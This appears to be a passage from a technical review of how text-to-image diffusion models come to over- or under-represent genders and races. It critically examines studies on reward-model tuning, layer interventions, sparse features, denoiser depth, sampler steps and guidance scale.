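Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested how the people in an image change when its score is raised. They used three generators that draw an image in one step, so the image depends only on the prompt and the starting noise. For 15 occupations, they searched for noise that produced a particular kind of person from a neutral prompt, such as an Asian woman for "photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise over 100 steps to raise the score, without changing the prompt or the generator's weights. Of the images first labelled non-White, 89.2% were labelled White after the adjustment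 with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward, another reward model, and 36.2% with plain CLIP. Of the images first labelled female, more than 39% were labelled male after the adjustment with ImageReward, and more than 26% with CLIP.

Noise tuned to produce an unusual result may be fragile, so almost any change might return the image to the generator's default. The reverse test counts against this explanation, because people mostly kept their original racial labels when the team lowered the score instead. A more serious problem is that CLIP assigned those labels. Where CLIP was also the scorer, the optimisation may have changed the features that CLIP's labels depend on more than it changed how the person looks to a viewer.

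A second experiment avoids that problem by scoring existing sets of matched faces, whose race and gender labels come with the data. For occupation prompts, the reward models tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States, which extends the pattern for doctors and nurses to many more occupations. Men also scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, but women did not score higher in mostly male ones.

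Scorers can respond to other features that a prompt doesn't specify. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that PickScore, MPS and two versions of HPS gave higher scores to more attractive faces. The link was weakest for ImageReward, and it disappeared when a language model wrote the captions. The paper suggests this is because ImageReward's instructions to annotators put the least emphasis on personal taste. But ImageReward had one of the strongest effects on race in the noise experiment, so a scorer that passes one test can still fail another.

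None of this shows that a scorer built on CLIP got its bias from CLIP. Cai and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared scorers that all started from the same CLIP model. For prompts that didn't mention gender, they subtracted each scorer's average standardised score for images of women from that for men. They also tuned one video generator with each of the scorers except plain CLIP. The table converts their results for the videos into percentages:

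| Scorer | Preference for men | Men in the videos after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | 90% |
| Plain CLIP | −0.07 | – |
| HPS 2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPS 2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| CLIP retrained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| CLIP retrained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

HPS 2.0's bias toward men must come from its further training, since plain CLIP slightly favors women. Cai and colleagues trace it to the training data, in which human annotators preferred the picture of a man for 18 of 26 activities. That count is weak evidence, because 26 fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

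The last two rows are much stronger evidence. The team trained both scorers on the same 2.94 million pairs of images and reversed only which gender was labelled as preferred. The same video generator produced 98% men with one scorer and 65% with the other. This directly tests one source of the bias, the preference labels, and few experiments on the text encoder are nearly as direct.

But the strength of a scorer's preference doesn't predict the size of the change. HPS 2.1 favours women only slightly, yet it reduced the share of men more than the scorer trained to favour women did. Some of the shift may therefore come from the tuning process or from other things the scorer rewards.

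Their published index of White overrepresentation falls from 0.64 to 0.37 after tuning with HPS 2.0, but the share of White people in the videos may have hardly changed. The index values add up to zero only if the reference is an even split among the ethnic groups that appeared in the videos, and only two of the four groups remained after tuning. If that is the reference, the share of White people went from 89% to 87%.

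Anyone comparing released generators to learn about their text encoders needs to know whether the developers tuned them, and with which scorer. The share of men in one video generator's output differed by 27 percentage points between a version tuned with HPS 2.0 and a version tuned with PickScore, though both used the same text encoder.

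## Intervening on cross-attention and other layers of the denoiser

Tuning with a scorer can change every weight in a denoiser. A narrower kind of experiment changes what one layer computes while the generator is producing an image. If this changes the gender of the person shown, that layer carries information about gender. That doesn't show that the layer determines the gender when the prompt leaves it open, which most of these experiments don't test.

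### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Causal tracing, which Hase and colleagues applied to facts in a language model, reached text-to-image models with Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. For a prompt such as "A dog in the style of van Gogh", it works like this:

1. In the clean run, the generator draws the picture normally, and the experimenters record what each layer computes.
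2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "van Gogh" before the text encoder processes them. The picture loses the style.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but copy in one layer's activations from the clean run, at every denoising step if the layer is in the U-Net.
4. They measure how well the new picture matches the original prompt, using CLIPScore. A high score means that this one layer was enough to bring the style back.

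The team did this for each of the U-Net's 70 layers and for the layers of the text encoder. A small panel of people judged sample pictures to set the score above which a layer counted as causal. The prompts covered objects, styles, colours and actions, but not gender, race or age.

In the U-Net, many layers could restore an attribute, and which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer mattered only for style, and the cross-attention layer in the middle block mattered only for actions. In the text encoder, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject was the only site that mattered, and it mattered for every attribute.

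The noise was added to the encoder's input, so any information the U-Net lost had come from the encoder. Finding one site in the encoder and many in the U-Net therefore doesn't mean that the encoder contributes less.

The results for cross-attention show another limit of the method. The cross-attention layers were mostly not causal, even though the U-Net has no other access to the prompt. This is probably because the U-Net receives the prompt through many cross-attention layers. When one is restored, the others still receive the corrupted version, whereas a later layer of another type may contain information from several cross-attention layers. Tracing one layer at a time can therefore miss the layers where information enters the U-Net, even when it finds those where information is concentrated.

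The procedure also doesn't transfer easily to "a photo of a nurse". The prompt has no gender word to corrupt, and adding noise to "nurse" would remove the occupation along with any gender associated with it. CLIPScore would be a poor measure of success, because photographs of women scored higher for "nurse" in the audit by Kuchlous and colleagues. A layer that restored a male nurse would therefore score lower than one that restored a female nurse.

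### Swapping gender words in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, avoided the first problem by using prompts that state a gender or race. They studied FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoisers are transformers instead of U-Nets. In a U-Net, every cross-attention layer uses the same prompt embedding, but in these transformers, image and text tokens attend to each other, so the text vectors change from layer to layer.

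Each test used two prompts with the same occupation, such as "male nurse" (the source) and "female nurse" (the target), and the same starting noise. The team repeated the source run but replaced one layer's output with the target's. They replaced it only for the image tokens, and only in the early part of generation, from time 1.0 (pure noise) to 0.7. The layer's score is

$$C(l)=1-\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x_l^{(s\leftarrow t)},\,x^{(t)}\big),$$

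where $x_l^{(s\leftarrow t)}$ is the patched picture, $x^{(t)}$ is the target picture, and LPIPS is a measure of how different two pictures look to people. After averaging over gender and race prompts, four layers stood out in FLUX.1-dev (2, 18, 26 and 54). The peaks were less distinct in Stable Diffusion 3, where the team selected layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. They call these layers "semantic binding hubs".

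The score has no zero point for gender. Two pictures from the same noise already look alike, so a patch that does nothing still scores well above zero. If $C_0$ is the score of the unpatched source picture, the share of the gap that a layer closes is

$$\frac{C(l)-C_0}{1-C_0}.$$

With $C_0=0.60$, for example, a score of 0.70 means that the patch closed only a quarter of the gap. This correction wouldn't change the order of the layers for a given pair, but it would show how much each layer matters. LPIPS also responds to background, lighting and pose. Chen and colleagues assume that swapping one word leaves everything else fairly stable, yet their own attention analysis links the earliest hubs to the picture's overall layout. Applying a gender classifier to the patched pictures would separate changes in gender from these other changes.

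They also assume that demographic attributes settle early in denoising. In *OASIS Uncovers*, Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) proposed a score for tracking stereotyped attributes as they emerge in the latent during generation. Knowing when attributes emerge helps in choosing when to intervene, but it can't separate the encoder's contribution from the denoiser's, because both affect generation from the first step. Attributes that emerge early aren't necessarily fixed, since *LightFair* removed more than half of the gender imbalance without repairing the first quarter of the steps.

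### What steering the hubs achieved

Chen and colleagues then trained a vector for each hub and attribute. Adding the vector to the image tokens of a source run is meant to make that run resemble the target run. They trained the vectors on 30 occupations and tested them on 100 others, with six images per prompt.

Their fairness score is 1 for an even split and 0 if only one group appears. For two groups it equals twice the minority's share. In FLUX.1-dev, the score for gender rose from 0.084 to 0.600, which corresponds to a minority share of 4% before and 30% after. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3, including versions that test the design:

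| Intervention | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Raw differences between target and source runs | 0.090 | 0.183 |
| Trained vectors, "bottom" layers | 0.303 | 0.290 |
| Trained vectors, random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 |
| Trained vectors, hub layers | 0.597 | 0.656 |

A score near 0.6 may be closer to balance than it looks. If the team calculated it separately for each occupation, a balanced generator would average only 0.69 for gender, because six images usually don't split evenly. Quality fell only slightly, with CLIP's measure of prompt match dropping from 0.707 to 0.696 for the gender repair.

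The row for random layers provides the control needed in light of Wang and Veitch's work on language models. Steering random layers achieved about two thirds of the hubs' improvement for gender and a slightly larger share for race. Steering the hubs therefore works better, but steering other layers produces much of the same effect.

The raw differences did not improve gender balance, and Chen and colleagues explain that such differences tend to absorb changes in background and lighting. The tracing score depends on copying activations that contain those same differences, so it is more likely that some hubs stood out for reasons unrelated to gender or race.

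Even the full improvement is weak evidence of where the default came from, because the operator sets the proportions by choosing which vector to apply and how often.

### A shared default cancels out

Swapping stated genders can miss the source of a default entirely. Consider an invented denoiser in which the log-odds of drawing a woman for any nurse prompt are

$$6g+2,$$

where $g$ is $+1$ if the prompt says "female", $-1$ if it says "male" and 0 if it says neither. Layer A reads the gender word and supplies $6g$. Layer B adds 2 for every nurse. The neutral prompt gives 88% women, all because of layer B.

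Suppose we trace this model by copying each layer's output from the "female nurse" run into the "male nurse" run. Copying layer A's output raises the log-odds from −4 to 8, so nearly every image that showed a man now shows a woman. Copying layer B's changes nothing, because layer B added 2 in both runs. The trace would therefore identify layer A, even though layer A plays no part in the default.

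The effects of real layers don't add so neatly, and one layer may do both jobs. Researchers could still test for the default directly by copying activations from a run on "a photo of a nurse" into a run on "a photo of a person", then using a classifier to count how often each patch changed a man into a woman. This would show where in the denoiser the occupation affects gender. It would not show whether the denoiser learned that link from its training images or was passing on a bias in the text embedding.

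Chen and colleagues followed the text vectors through the Stable Diffusion 3 transformer for a neutral prompt, a stereotyped one and a counter-stereotyped one. The neutral vectors quickly became more similar to the stereotyped ones. They explain this as a loop in which the emerging image starts to show the stereotype, information about it passes from the image tokens to the text tokens, and the altered text tokens make the image more stereotyped.

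They argue that a neutral prompt should not align with either side if information flowed only from text to image. This holds only if the encoder placed the neutral prompt evenly between the other two. If "nurse" started slightly nearer to "female nurse", attention among the text tokens could widen the gap without any influence from the image. The steering experiment is better evidence for the loop. Steering only the image tokens also moved the text vectors, so the image can influence the text. Rerunning the neutral prompts with the text tokens blocked from attending to the image tokens would test whether this influence causes the original drift.

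### Sparse features in the U-Net's bottleneck

Because whole layers mix many kinds of information, *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for smaller units. Its method, DiffLens, works on the bottleneck of the U-Net, the middle layer where the image representation has its lowest resolution.

A sparse autoencoder first rewrites the bottleneck's activations $\mathbf h$ as a much longer list of features $\mathbf s$, of which only the $k$ largest are allowed to be non-zero:

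$$\mathbf s=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf h-\mathbf b)\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf h}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf s+\mathbf b.$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf h}$ as close to $\mathbf h$ as possible. Ideally, each feature then stands for one recognisable thing, such as short hair.

The next step ranks the features. A small classifier $F$ estimates the probability of an attribute, such as "male", from the features. Feature $i$ receives the score

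$$S_i=(s_i-s_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(\mathbf s'+\alpha(\mathbf s-\mathbf s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\mathbf s'$ is a reference point. This adds up how strongly the classifier responds to the feature along a straight path from the reference to the actual values. Shi and colleagues summed the scores over 1,000 generated images per attribute and kept the highest-scoring features. During generation they multiply these features by a constant, or add one, and turn the result back into bottleneck activations.

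They tested this on Stable Diffusion with four occupations and on P2, a generator of celebrity faces that takes no text at all. Their measure of imbalance is the distance between the observed shares and equal shares:

| Attribute | Stable Diffusion before | Stable Diffusion after | P2 before | P2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.046 | 0.226 | 0.002 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.049 | 0.592 | 0.401 |
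| Race | 0.558 | 0.401 | 0.718 | 0.447 |

For gender, a score of 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.046 to about 53 to 47. The method worked much less well for race, where Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning method lowered Stable Diffusion's score to 0.198. Scaling the features could also make larger changes. It reversed P2's usual ratio of about three men to seven women while mostly preserving smiles, glasses and backgrounds.

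The ranking contributed a good deal to this. Choosing the most active sparse features in P2 instead of the highest-scoring ones raised the gender imbalance from 0.226 to 0.303. Applying the ranking to the original neurons, without the sparse autoencoder, reduced the imbalance to 0.072 but damaged image quality.

Shi and colleagues call the selected units "bias features", but the classifier ranks them by how strongly they indicate a gender. On inspection, they included features for short hair, moustaches and poses. Even a perfectly balanced generator would need features for short hair and moustaches, and scaling those features would also change its mix of men and women. The experiment identifies features that control how gender looks but doesn't test which of them the word "nurse" activates too often.

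P2 is a useful control because it has no text encoder, so its skew shows that a denoiser can have a skewed distribution of its own. In Stable Diffusion, cross-attention brings in the prompt before the activations reach the bottleneck, so the same features could be responding to a skew in the text embedding. Because the method balanced gender in both systems, its success in Stable Diffusion can't show whether the skew there comes from the denoiser or the embedding.

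### Editing the weights that read the prompt

The U-Net first processes the prompt embedding with the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, which makes them a natural target for repairs. TIME adjusts these matrices so that the vectors for "a CEO" produce roughly the keys and values that "a female CEO" used to produce. This change can spread to related occupations, for instance by making images of teachers show women even more often. UCE, a later method, therefore adds a list of concepts whose outputs should stay the same.

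In *MIST*, Yesiltepe, Akdemir and Yanardag (2024) edit the matrices using only the vector at the end marker, which is computed from the whole prompt. They report that replacing only this vector in "a woman" with the one from "a woman with lipstick" adds lipstick and leaves the rest of the face much the same.

Let $\Delta$ be the end-marker vector of "a female nurse" minus that of "a nurse". For each matrix, MIST minimises

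$$\lVert W\Delta\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_{\mathrm{old}}\rVert^2.$$

The first term makes the two prompts look alike to the denoiser, and the second keeps the matrix close to its original value. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W=W_{\mathrm{old}}\left(I-\frac{\Delta\Delta^{\top}}{\lambda+\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}\right),$$

so the edit makes the matrix less sensitive to the direction $\Delta$. It would weaken a gender lean that reached the U-Net along that direction. Unless the vector for "a nurse" is at right angles to $\Delta$, though, the edit also shifts the keys and values for "a nurse" itself, and the shift could offset a preference in some later layer.

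Yesiltepe and colleagues continue the fine-tuning until the generated images are evenly split, as measured with CLIP, so the repair can succeed wherever the skew arose. Editing many layers at once can work even when restoring any single layer has no effect, which would explain why the edits succeed although Basu and colleagues' tracing found that most cross-attention layers were not causal.

### Overlap between gender and profession in attention maps

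Cross-attention also produces maps showing which parts of a picture respond to which word. In *BIASMAP*, Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025) used these maps to look for bias that might remain after the numbers of men and women have been balanced.

They generated 100 images for each of 20 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using neutral prompts such as "A photo of the face of a nurse". Then they encoded a second prompt that adds "and gender" and computed attention between the image's queries and this prompt's keys. This gives an attention map for the word "gender" even though the original prompt didn't contain it. They kept the region with the strongest attention in the gender map and in the profession map, and divided the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. The result is 0 if the regions don't overlap and 1 if they are identical.

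| Method | Gap between shares of men and women | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.363 |
| Fair Diffusion (Friedrich and colleagues) | 0.14 | 0.393 |
| Steering the bottleneck | 0.09 | 0.312 |
| BiasMap's own repair | 0.48 | 0.215 |
| Fair Diffusion with BiasMap's repair | 0.16 | 0.189 |

Fair Diffusion, which alternates the requested gender, removed most of the gap, but the overlap rose slightly. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that professions remain gendered inside the model even when the output looks balanced.

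The overlap is a doubtful measure of that. The word in the second prompt is "gender", which favours neither men nor women, so its map can't show a bias towards either. In a close-up of a nurse, the maps for "nurse" and "gender" should both highlight the person, even in a generator with no stereotypes. If each region covers 30% of the picture, as in the settings for BiasMap's repair, an overlap of 0.363 means 53% of one region lies inside the other. After Fair Diffusion, that share is 56%. If the regions were placed at random, it would be about 30%.

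The published figures for individual occupations also count against reading the overlap as stereotyping. Journalists were almost evenly split between men and women and had an overlap of 0.434, while mechanics were 94% one gender and had an overlap of only 0.175. Across all 20 occupations, the correlation between the overlap and the gender gap is about −0.3. This could be chance with so few occupations, but it gives no sign that more overlap means more skew.

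BiasMap's repair is a more direct test, because it pushes the latent towards less overlap at each step. It reduced the overlap by 41%, but the gender gap only fell from 0.59 to 0.48, so most of the skew doesn't depend on the two regions overlapping.

Chakraborty and colleagues give two different answers about the source of bias. One of their main findings is that bias begins in the U-Net's internal representations, because overlap is highest in the first and last high-resolution blocks. Elsewhere they write that the proportions in the output are "mostly controlled by CLIP", but they don't test this. The block results wouldn't settle the question anyway, because overlap was lowest around the bottleneck, where Shi and colleagues gained almost complete control over gender.

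### A misread prompt or a skewed visual concept

Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026), in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, distinguish two sources of bias. The encoder can encode "nurse" as something like "female nurse", or the denoiser's visual concept of a nurse can be so skewed that it would produce mostly women however well the encoder represented the word. They believe that both happen.

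To compare the two components, they built a graph of concepts for each in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the encoder's graph, the link between two concepts is the cosine similarity of their average text vectors, and "nurse" is closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". The U-Net has no single vector for a concept, so its graph takes more work:

1. The generator draws a picture for the concept, and CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches it.
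2. For every head in the cross-attention layers, the team calculates how sensitive this score is to small changes in the weights.
3. They keep only the heads whose sensitivity is more than two standard deviations above the average. The result is the concept's "fingerprint".
4. The link between two concepts is the cosine similarity of their fingerprints, averaged over the query, key and value matrices.

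Mansi and colleagues conclude that the denoiser's graph mirrors the bias in the encoder's. They don't quantify the agreement between the two graphs, so it's hard to tell how close it is or how many occupations it covers.

The denoiser would mirror the text encoder to some extent even if it had inherited no bias from it, because both learned from similar web data. The denoiser could learn from LAION's pictures alone to draw "nurse" and "female nurse" with much the same weights. The graphs would also match if the denoiser had adapted to the encoder's bias.

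A third explanation is that the denoiser's graph may partly match the encoder's because CLIP is used in the measurement. CLIPScore uses CLIP's own text vectors, so if CLIP treats two phrases as similar, similar changes to the picture, and therefore to the weights, will tend to raise the score for both. If the generator also draws women for both phrases, the pictures themselves will be alike. Repeating the measurement with a scorer unrelated to CLIP would show how much of the agreement remains.

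CO-ALIGN, the repair based on these graphs, gives a better indication of how the components depend on each other. It first retrains the encoder until "nurse" is equally close to "male nurse" and "female nurse", then retrains the cross-attention weights to match the new encoder. In the examples shown, the first step alone produced pictures that no longer depicted the concept, and the second step restored it. This fits the earlier point that a denoiser adapts to the embeddings it was trained on.

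The full repair reduced the gender imbalance from 0.564 to 0.032 on the measure Shi and colleagues used. Mansi and colleagues take this as support for their view that both components need correcting. But the fine-tuning method of Shen and colleagues reached 0.050 and DiffLens reached 0.046, and each changed only one component. These scores differ from the full repair's by about one percentage point in the share of women. The main reasons for correcting both are that it keeps the pictures coherent and that it reduces racial imbalance more. On race, CO-ALIGN reached 0.043, and no other method in the comparison got below 0.17.

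The graphs could still help to distinguish inheritance from shared data if experimenters built them for the denoisers in a clean encoder swap. If the denoiser's graph changed along with the encoder's, inheritance would be the better explanation. If both denoisers still linked "nurse" to "female nurse" equally strongly, the images would have been enough for them to learn the link.

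## Generators without a text encoder, and changes of depth or sampler

P2, the face generator that Shi and colleagues tested alongside Stable Diffusion, is an unconditional model. It takes no text input and generates images like those in its training set.

When a generator takes no prompt, the whole training set is the right reference, and researchers don't have to decide which captions match a prompt. If 55% of the training faces and 60% of the generated faces are women, a text encoder can't be the cause of the difference. The extra 5 points must come from how the denoiser learned, how the sampling program ran it, or how the researchers labelled the faces.

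### Two studies of face generators

Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, trained a small diffusion model on each of two collections. FFHQ has 70,000 photographs from Flickr, and FairFace-BW consists of the 28,760 photographs labelled Black or White in a larger collection. They generated as many faces as each model had trained on and used ResNet-18 classifiers to label them:

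| Collection | Group | Training faces | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | Women | 55.3% | 58% |
| FairFace-BW | Men | 51.4% | 54% |
| FairFace-BW | White people | 57.5% | 66% |

The larger group's share rose each time. With this many faces, the standard error is at most 0.3 points, so labelling is a bigger concern than sampling noise. The training shares come from existing labels (for gender in FFHQ, from a separate dataset), while the generated shares come from the classifiers. On real faces, the race classifier was wrong 3% of the time and the gender classifiers less than 1%. Labelling errors therefore can't easily explain the 8.5-point rise for White faces, unless they were much more common on generated faces. The gender shifts of less than 3 points are less certain.

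Perera and Patel also trained models on balanced subsets of 300 to 10,000 faces. With subsets of FFHQ, the models trained on 300 and 10,000 faces generated mostly women, the one trained on 1,000 generated more men than women, and those trained on 700 and 5,000 stayed close to an even split. This looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of dataset size.

Diffusion models trained on equal numbers of Black and White faces strongly favoured White faces, especially when trained on subsets of 5,000 and 10,000 images. But the models trained on those two subsets also produced poor pictures, with FID scores of about 89 to 106. A GAN, an older type of generator that makes a picture in one pass, scored 17 to 28 on subsets of the same sizes and stayed close to an even split. The extreme results may therefore come from denoisers that fitted their data badly.

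Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, found smaller shifts. They chose unconditional models partly to keep guidance from affecting the result, and trained them on CelebA (about 200,000 celebrity photographs) and DeepFashion (clothing photographs). They used the same classifier to label 10,000 generated pictures and a set of real pictures held back from training, so some of its errors should cancel out.

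For clear-cut attributes, such as eyeglasses or gender, the average shift was 0.71 percentage points on CelebA and 0.98 on DeepFashion. For graded attributes, such as smiling or looking young, it was 3.25 and 4.73. The team sorted attributes by how many pictures score close to the classifier's cut-off $t$. If every generated picture's score moves by $\delta$, the share above the cut-off changes by

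$$\left|\int_{t-\delta}^{t} f(x)\,dx\right|\approx |\delta|\, f(t),$$

where $f$ is the density of the scores. A move of 0.3 shifts about 3% of the pictures across the cut-off if the density there is 0.10, but only 0.3% if it is 0.01. A small change in the pictures can therefore look like a large change in the share of people who are smiling.

This problem affects gender less, and the classifier identified gender correctly for 98.4% of the held-back faces. But 0.71 is an average over about fourteen attributes, so gender could have shifted by up to 10 points if the other attributes had not changed. The held-back photographs also show different celebrities from those in the training set, and the share of men may differ slightly between the two sets.

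Perera and Patel found that GANs preserved the training shares better than diffusion models did, but Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that a GAN shifted more than their large diffusion model. Perera and Patel used StyleGAN2-ADA, which was designed for small training sets, while Zhang and colleagues used BigGAN. One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that whichever model fits its data worse shifts more. Zhang and colleagues' small diffusion model also shifted more than their large one, which supports this. But BigGAN shifted more than the large diffusion model despite roughly matching it on a combined measure of quality, diversity and novelty, so a good score on such measures doesn't guarantee that a model preserves the training shares.

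### Deeper denoisers

In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained unconditional models of different depths, with two to six encoding blocks, the stages that turn a picture into an increasingly abstract description. On a set of handwritten digits with 90% sixes and 10% nines, the two-block model roughly reproduced the training proportions, while deeper models generated fewer nines. Splits of 80–20, 70–30 and 60–40 gave consistent results.

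They then trained models on CelebA and generated 10,000 faces:

| | Women | Difference from training share |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 58.32% | – |
| 2 blocks | 59.67% | +1.35 |
| 2 blocks, large | 59.15% | +0.83 |
| 3 blocks | 60.82% | +2.50 |
| 4 blocks | 62.78% | +4.46 |
| 5 blocks | 69.64% | +11.32 |
| 6 blocks | 71.15% | +12.83 |

The standard error is about half a point, so sampling noise can't explain the trend. The large two-block model controls for size. In the digit experiment, a large two-block model had almost as many parameters as the six-block model but behaved like the small two-block one.

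Hakemi and colleagues explain the trend by analogy with a classifier that lets the nearest training examples vote. They argue that a shallow network keeps individual training pictures apart, while a deep one merges similar pictures into groups that take on the character of their majority. If each generated face followed the majority among $k$ randomly chosen training faces, the share of women would rise from 58.32% in the training data to 62% for $k=3$ and about 71% for $k=11$. Real networks may not work this way. Voting would also preserve an even split, so it can't explain why Perera and Patel's models favoured White faces after training on balanced data.

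The table has one figure per depth and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. A deeper network may also need different training, so the trend could partly reflect how well each model had fitted its data. The six-block result is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' average for the same collection, which allows a gender shift of at most about 10 points. Still, the steady rise over five depths is good evidence that a denoiser's design can change the mix of people it generates, even without a text encoder.

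### The same weights with different sampler settings

Zhang and colleagues compared two sampling methods on their CelebA model and found smaller shifts with one, DDIM. Partly for that reason, they used DDIM for their main results, so the small shifts they report depend on the sampler as well as the denoiser.

Roos and colleagues examined such settings more systematically. Their small models take a class label, such as a digit or "young", instead of a text prompt. In the digit dataset, most digits of a class share a background colour, and in the face dataset, most young people are women and most old people are men. In one digit experiment, changing only the number of sampling steps raised the share of digits with their class's usual background colour from 46% to 74%, with little visible change in quality.

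They also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and asked a vision-language model whether each person was male. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% and the share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, so the odds of a man quadrupled. Even the smallest sample, 673 portraits, has a standard error of less than half a percentage point at these shares. An automatic quality score levelled off early while the share of men kept rising, so poor pictures at low step counts can't fully explain the rise.

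In the small digit models, the number of steps mattered only if the sampler added fresh noise during sampling. Noise added near the start or the end had almost no effect, probably because the colour was not yet determined at the start and was already fixed by the end. In Stable Diffusion, the number of steps mattered even without fresh noise.

Roos and colleagues suggest that a sampler with few steps makes numerical errors, which lead it to rarer outcomes, and that fresh noise gives a picture more chances to switch to the common outcome. But more switching can't by itself raise the common outcome's share. If 90% of pictures are heading for the usual colour, and those heading for a rare colour are nine times as likely to switch, equal numbers switch in each direction and the share stays at 90%. For the share to rise, some error in the denoiser or the sampler has to make more pictures switch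 to the usual colour than away from it.

These results make it harder to say what a model has learned. Roos and colleagues argue that sampling with a very large number of steps comes closest to the learned distribution, because it solves the denoising equations almost exactly. By that standard, the 98.7% is closer than the 94.9% to what Stable Diffusion 2.1 has learned about lawyers.

### How guidance can sharpen or reverse a mild skew

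Because guidance exaggerates the difference a prompt makes, its effect depends on the people the model draws for an empty prompt. Let $o_y$ be the odds of a woman for the prompt without guidance, and $o_\varnothing$ the odds for an empty prompt. If women and men differ in no other way that matters to the model, the ideal odds at guidance scale $s$ are

$$o_s=o_\varnothing\left(\frac{o_y}{o_\varnothing}\right)^{s}.$$

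Here is an invented prompt for which the model draws 58% women without guidance:

| Women for an empty prompt | Scale 1 (no guidance) | Scale 3 | Scale 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 72% | 92% |
| 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 63% | 58% | 48% | 26% |

In the first row, guidance amplifies the female majority, as in the earlier nurse example. In the last row, it turns the same 58% female majority into a large male majority, because the model produces an even higher share of women for an empty prompt. The encoder and the training pictures are the same at every guidance scale.

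Roos and colleagues saw a related effect in digits with ten background colours. Strong guidance amplified the usual colour for some digits but suppressed it for others, and the nines' usual grey disappeared. They explain that guidance pushes pictures away from the average, and so away from grey, which lies in the middle of the colour range.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, looked for this pattern in current generators by comparing the share of women at low and high guidance scales for 25 occupations, with four prompts each. In Stable Diffusion 3, raising the scale tended to lower the share of women if that share was below about 61% at the low scale, and to increase it if it was above. In FLUX.2 the crossing point was 63%. They inferred that both models lean female for an empty prompt. When they moved the empty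 prompt's embedding towards "male", the crossing points fell to 52% and 50%, as the formula predicts. CLIP labelled the people before and after this change, so a constant labelling error can't explain the drop.

This helps to explain why guidance in FLUX.2 strengthened the real-world majority for 96% of the prompts about mostly male occupations but only 40% of those about mostly female ones. Part of a male skew for "CEO" could therefore come from the model's response to an empty prompt. Over a wider set of 33 occupations, the share of women in FLUX.2's images varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between guidance scales of 1 and 5.

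Kim and colleagues found a similar drift without a text encoder. They used a classifier to steer an unconditional CelebA model towards smiling faces, and the share of women varied by 20.6 percentage points across guidance scales. For blond hair it varied by 39.2 points, but that figure overstates the problem because the classifier is off at the lowest scale, where the model generates faces with any hair colour. Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA, so even a generator that matched the training data exactly would produce many more women once the classifier steered it towards blond hair. Some of the change for smiling could have the same cause.

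Repaired models can also be sensitive to the guidance scale, so one that looks balanced at one setting may look skewed at another. Kim and colleagues retested the fine-tuning method of Shen and colleagues, applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a scale of 7.5. The share of women varied by 19.3 percentage points on average between scales of 2.5 and 12.5.

Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, audited three prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They had CLIP score each picture from 0 (feminine) to 1 (masculine), and estimated how far the average was from 0.5 at the worst guidance scale:

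| Prompt | Standard model | With Kim and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|
| lawyer | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| librarian | 0.41 to 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| scientist | 0.07 to 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.14 |

Lawyers scored as masculine and librarians as feminine at every guidance scale. Because the same scales produced opposite skews, guidance can't be the only cause. Either guidance acts on an existing difference in how the model responds to the two prompts, or CLIP is scoring the people's surroundings and clothes.

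To save time, Rahman and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the score without generating every picture, which cut the time per sample from 5.0 seconds to 0.26. But for the scientist prompt at a scale of 20, the predicted and actual scores were 0.093 apart in Wasserstein distance, so their averages could differ by up to that much. That is almost as large as the gap of 0.10 that the audit tolerates, and the published intervals don't account for this error. The audit is precise enough to detect the skew in pictures of lawyers, but not to determine whether a gap close to 0.10 is within the tolerance.

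### Comparing generators at different settings

These effects are large enough to mislead anyone who compares generators to learn about their text encoders. Kim and colleagues list default guidance scales of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2, so comparing these models at their defaults also varies the guidance scale. In the first row of the worked example, one model produces 72% women at a scale of 3 and 92% at 7.5. Someone who thought these results came from two different models might attribute the 20-point gap to their encoders or training data.

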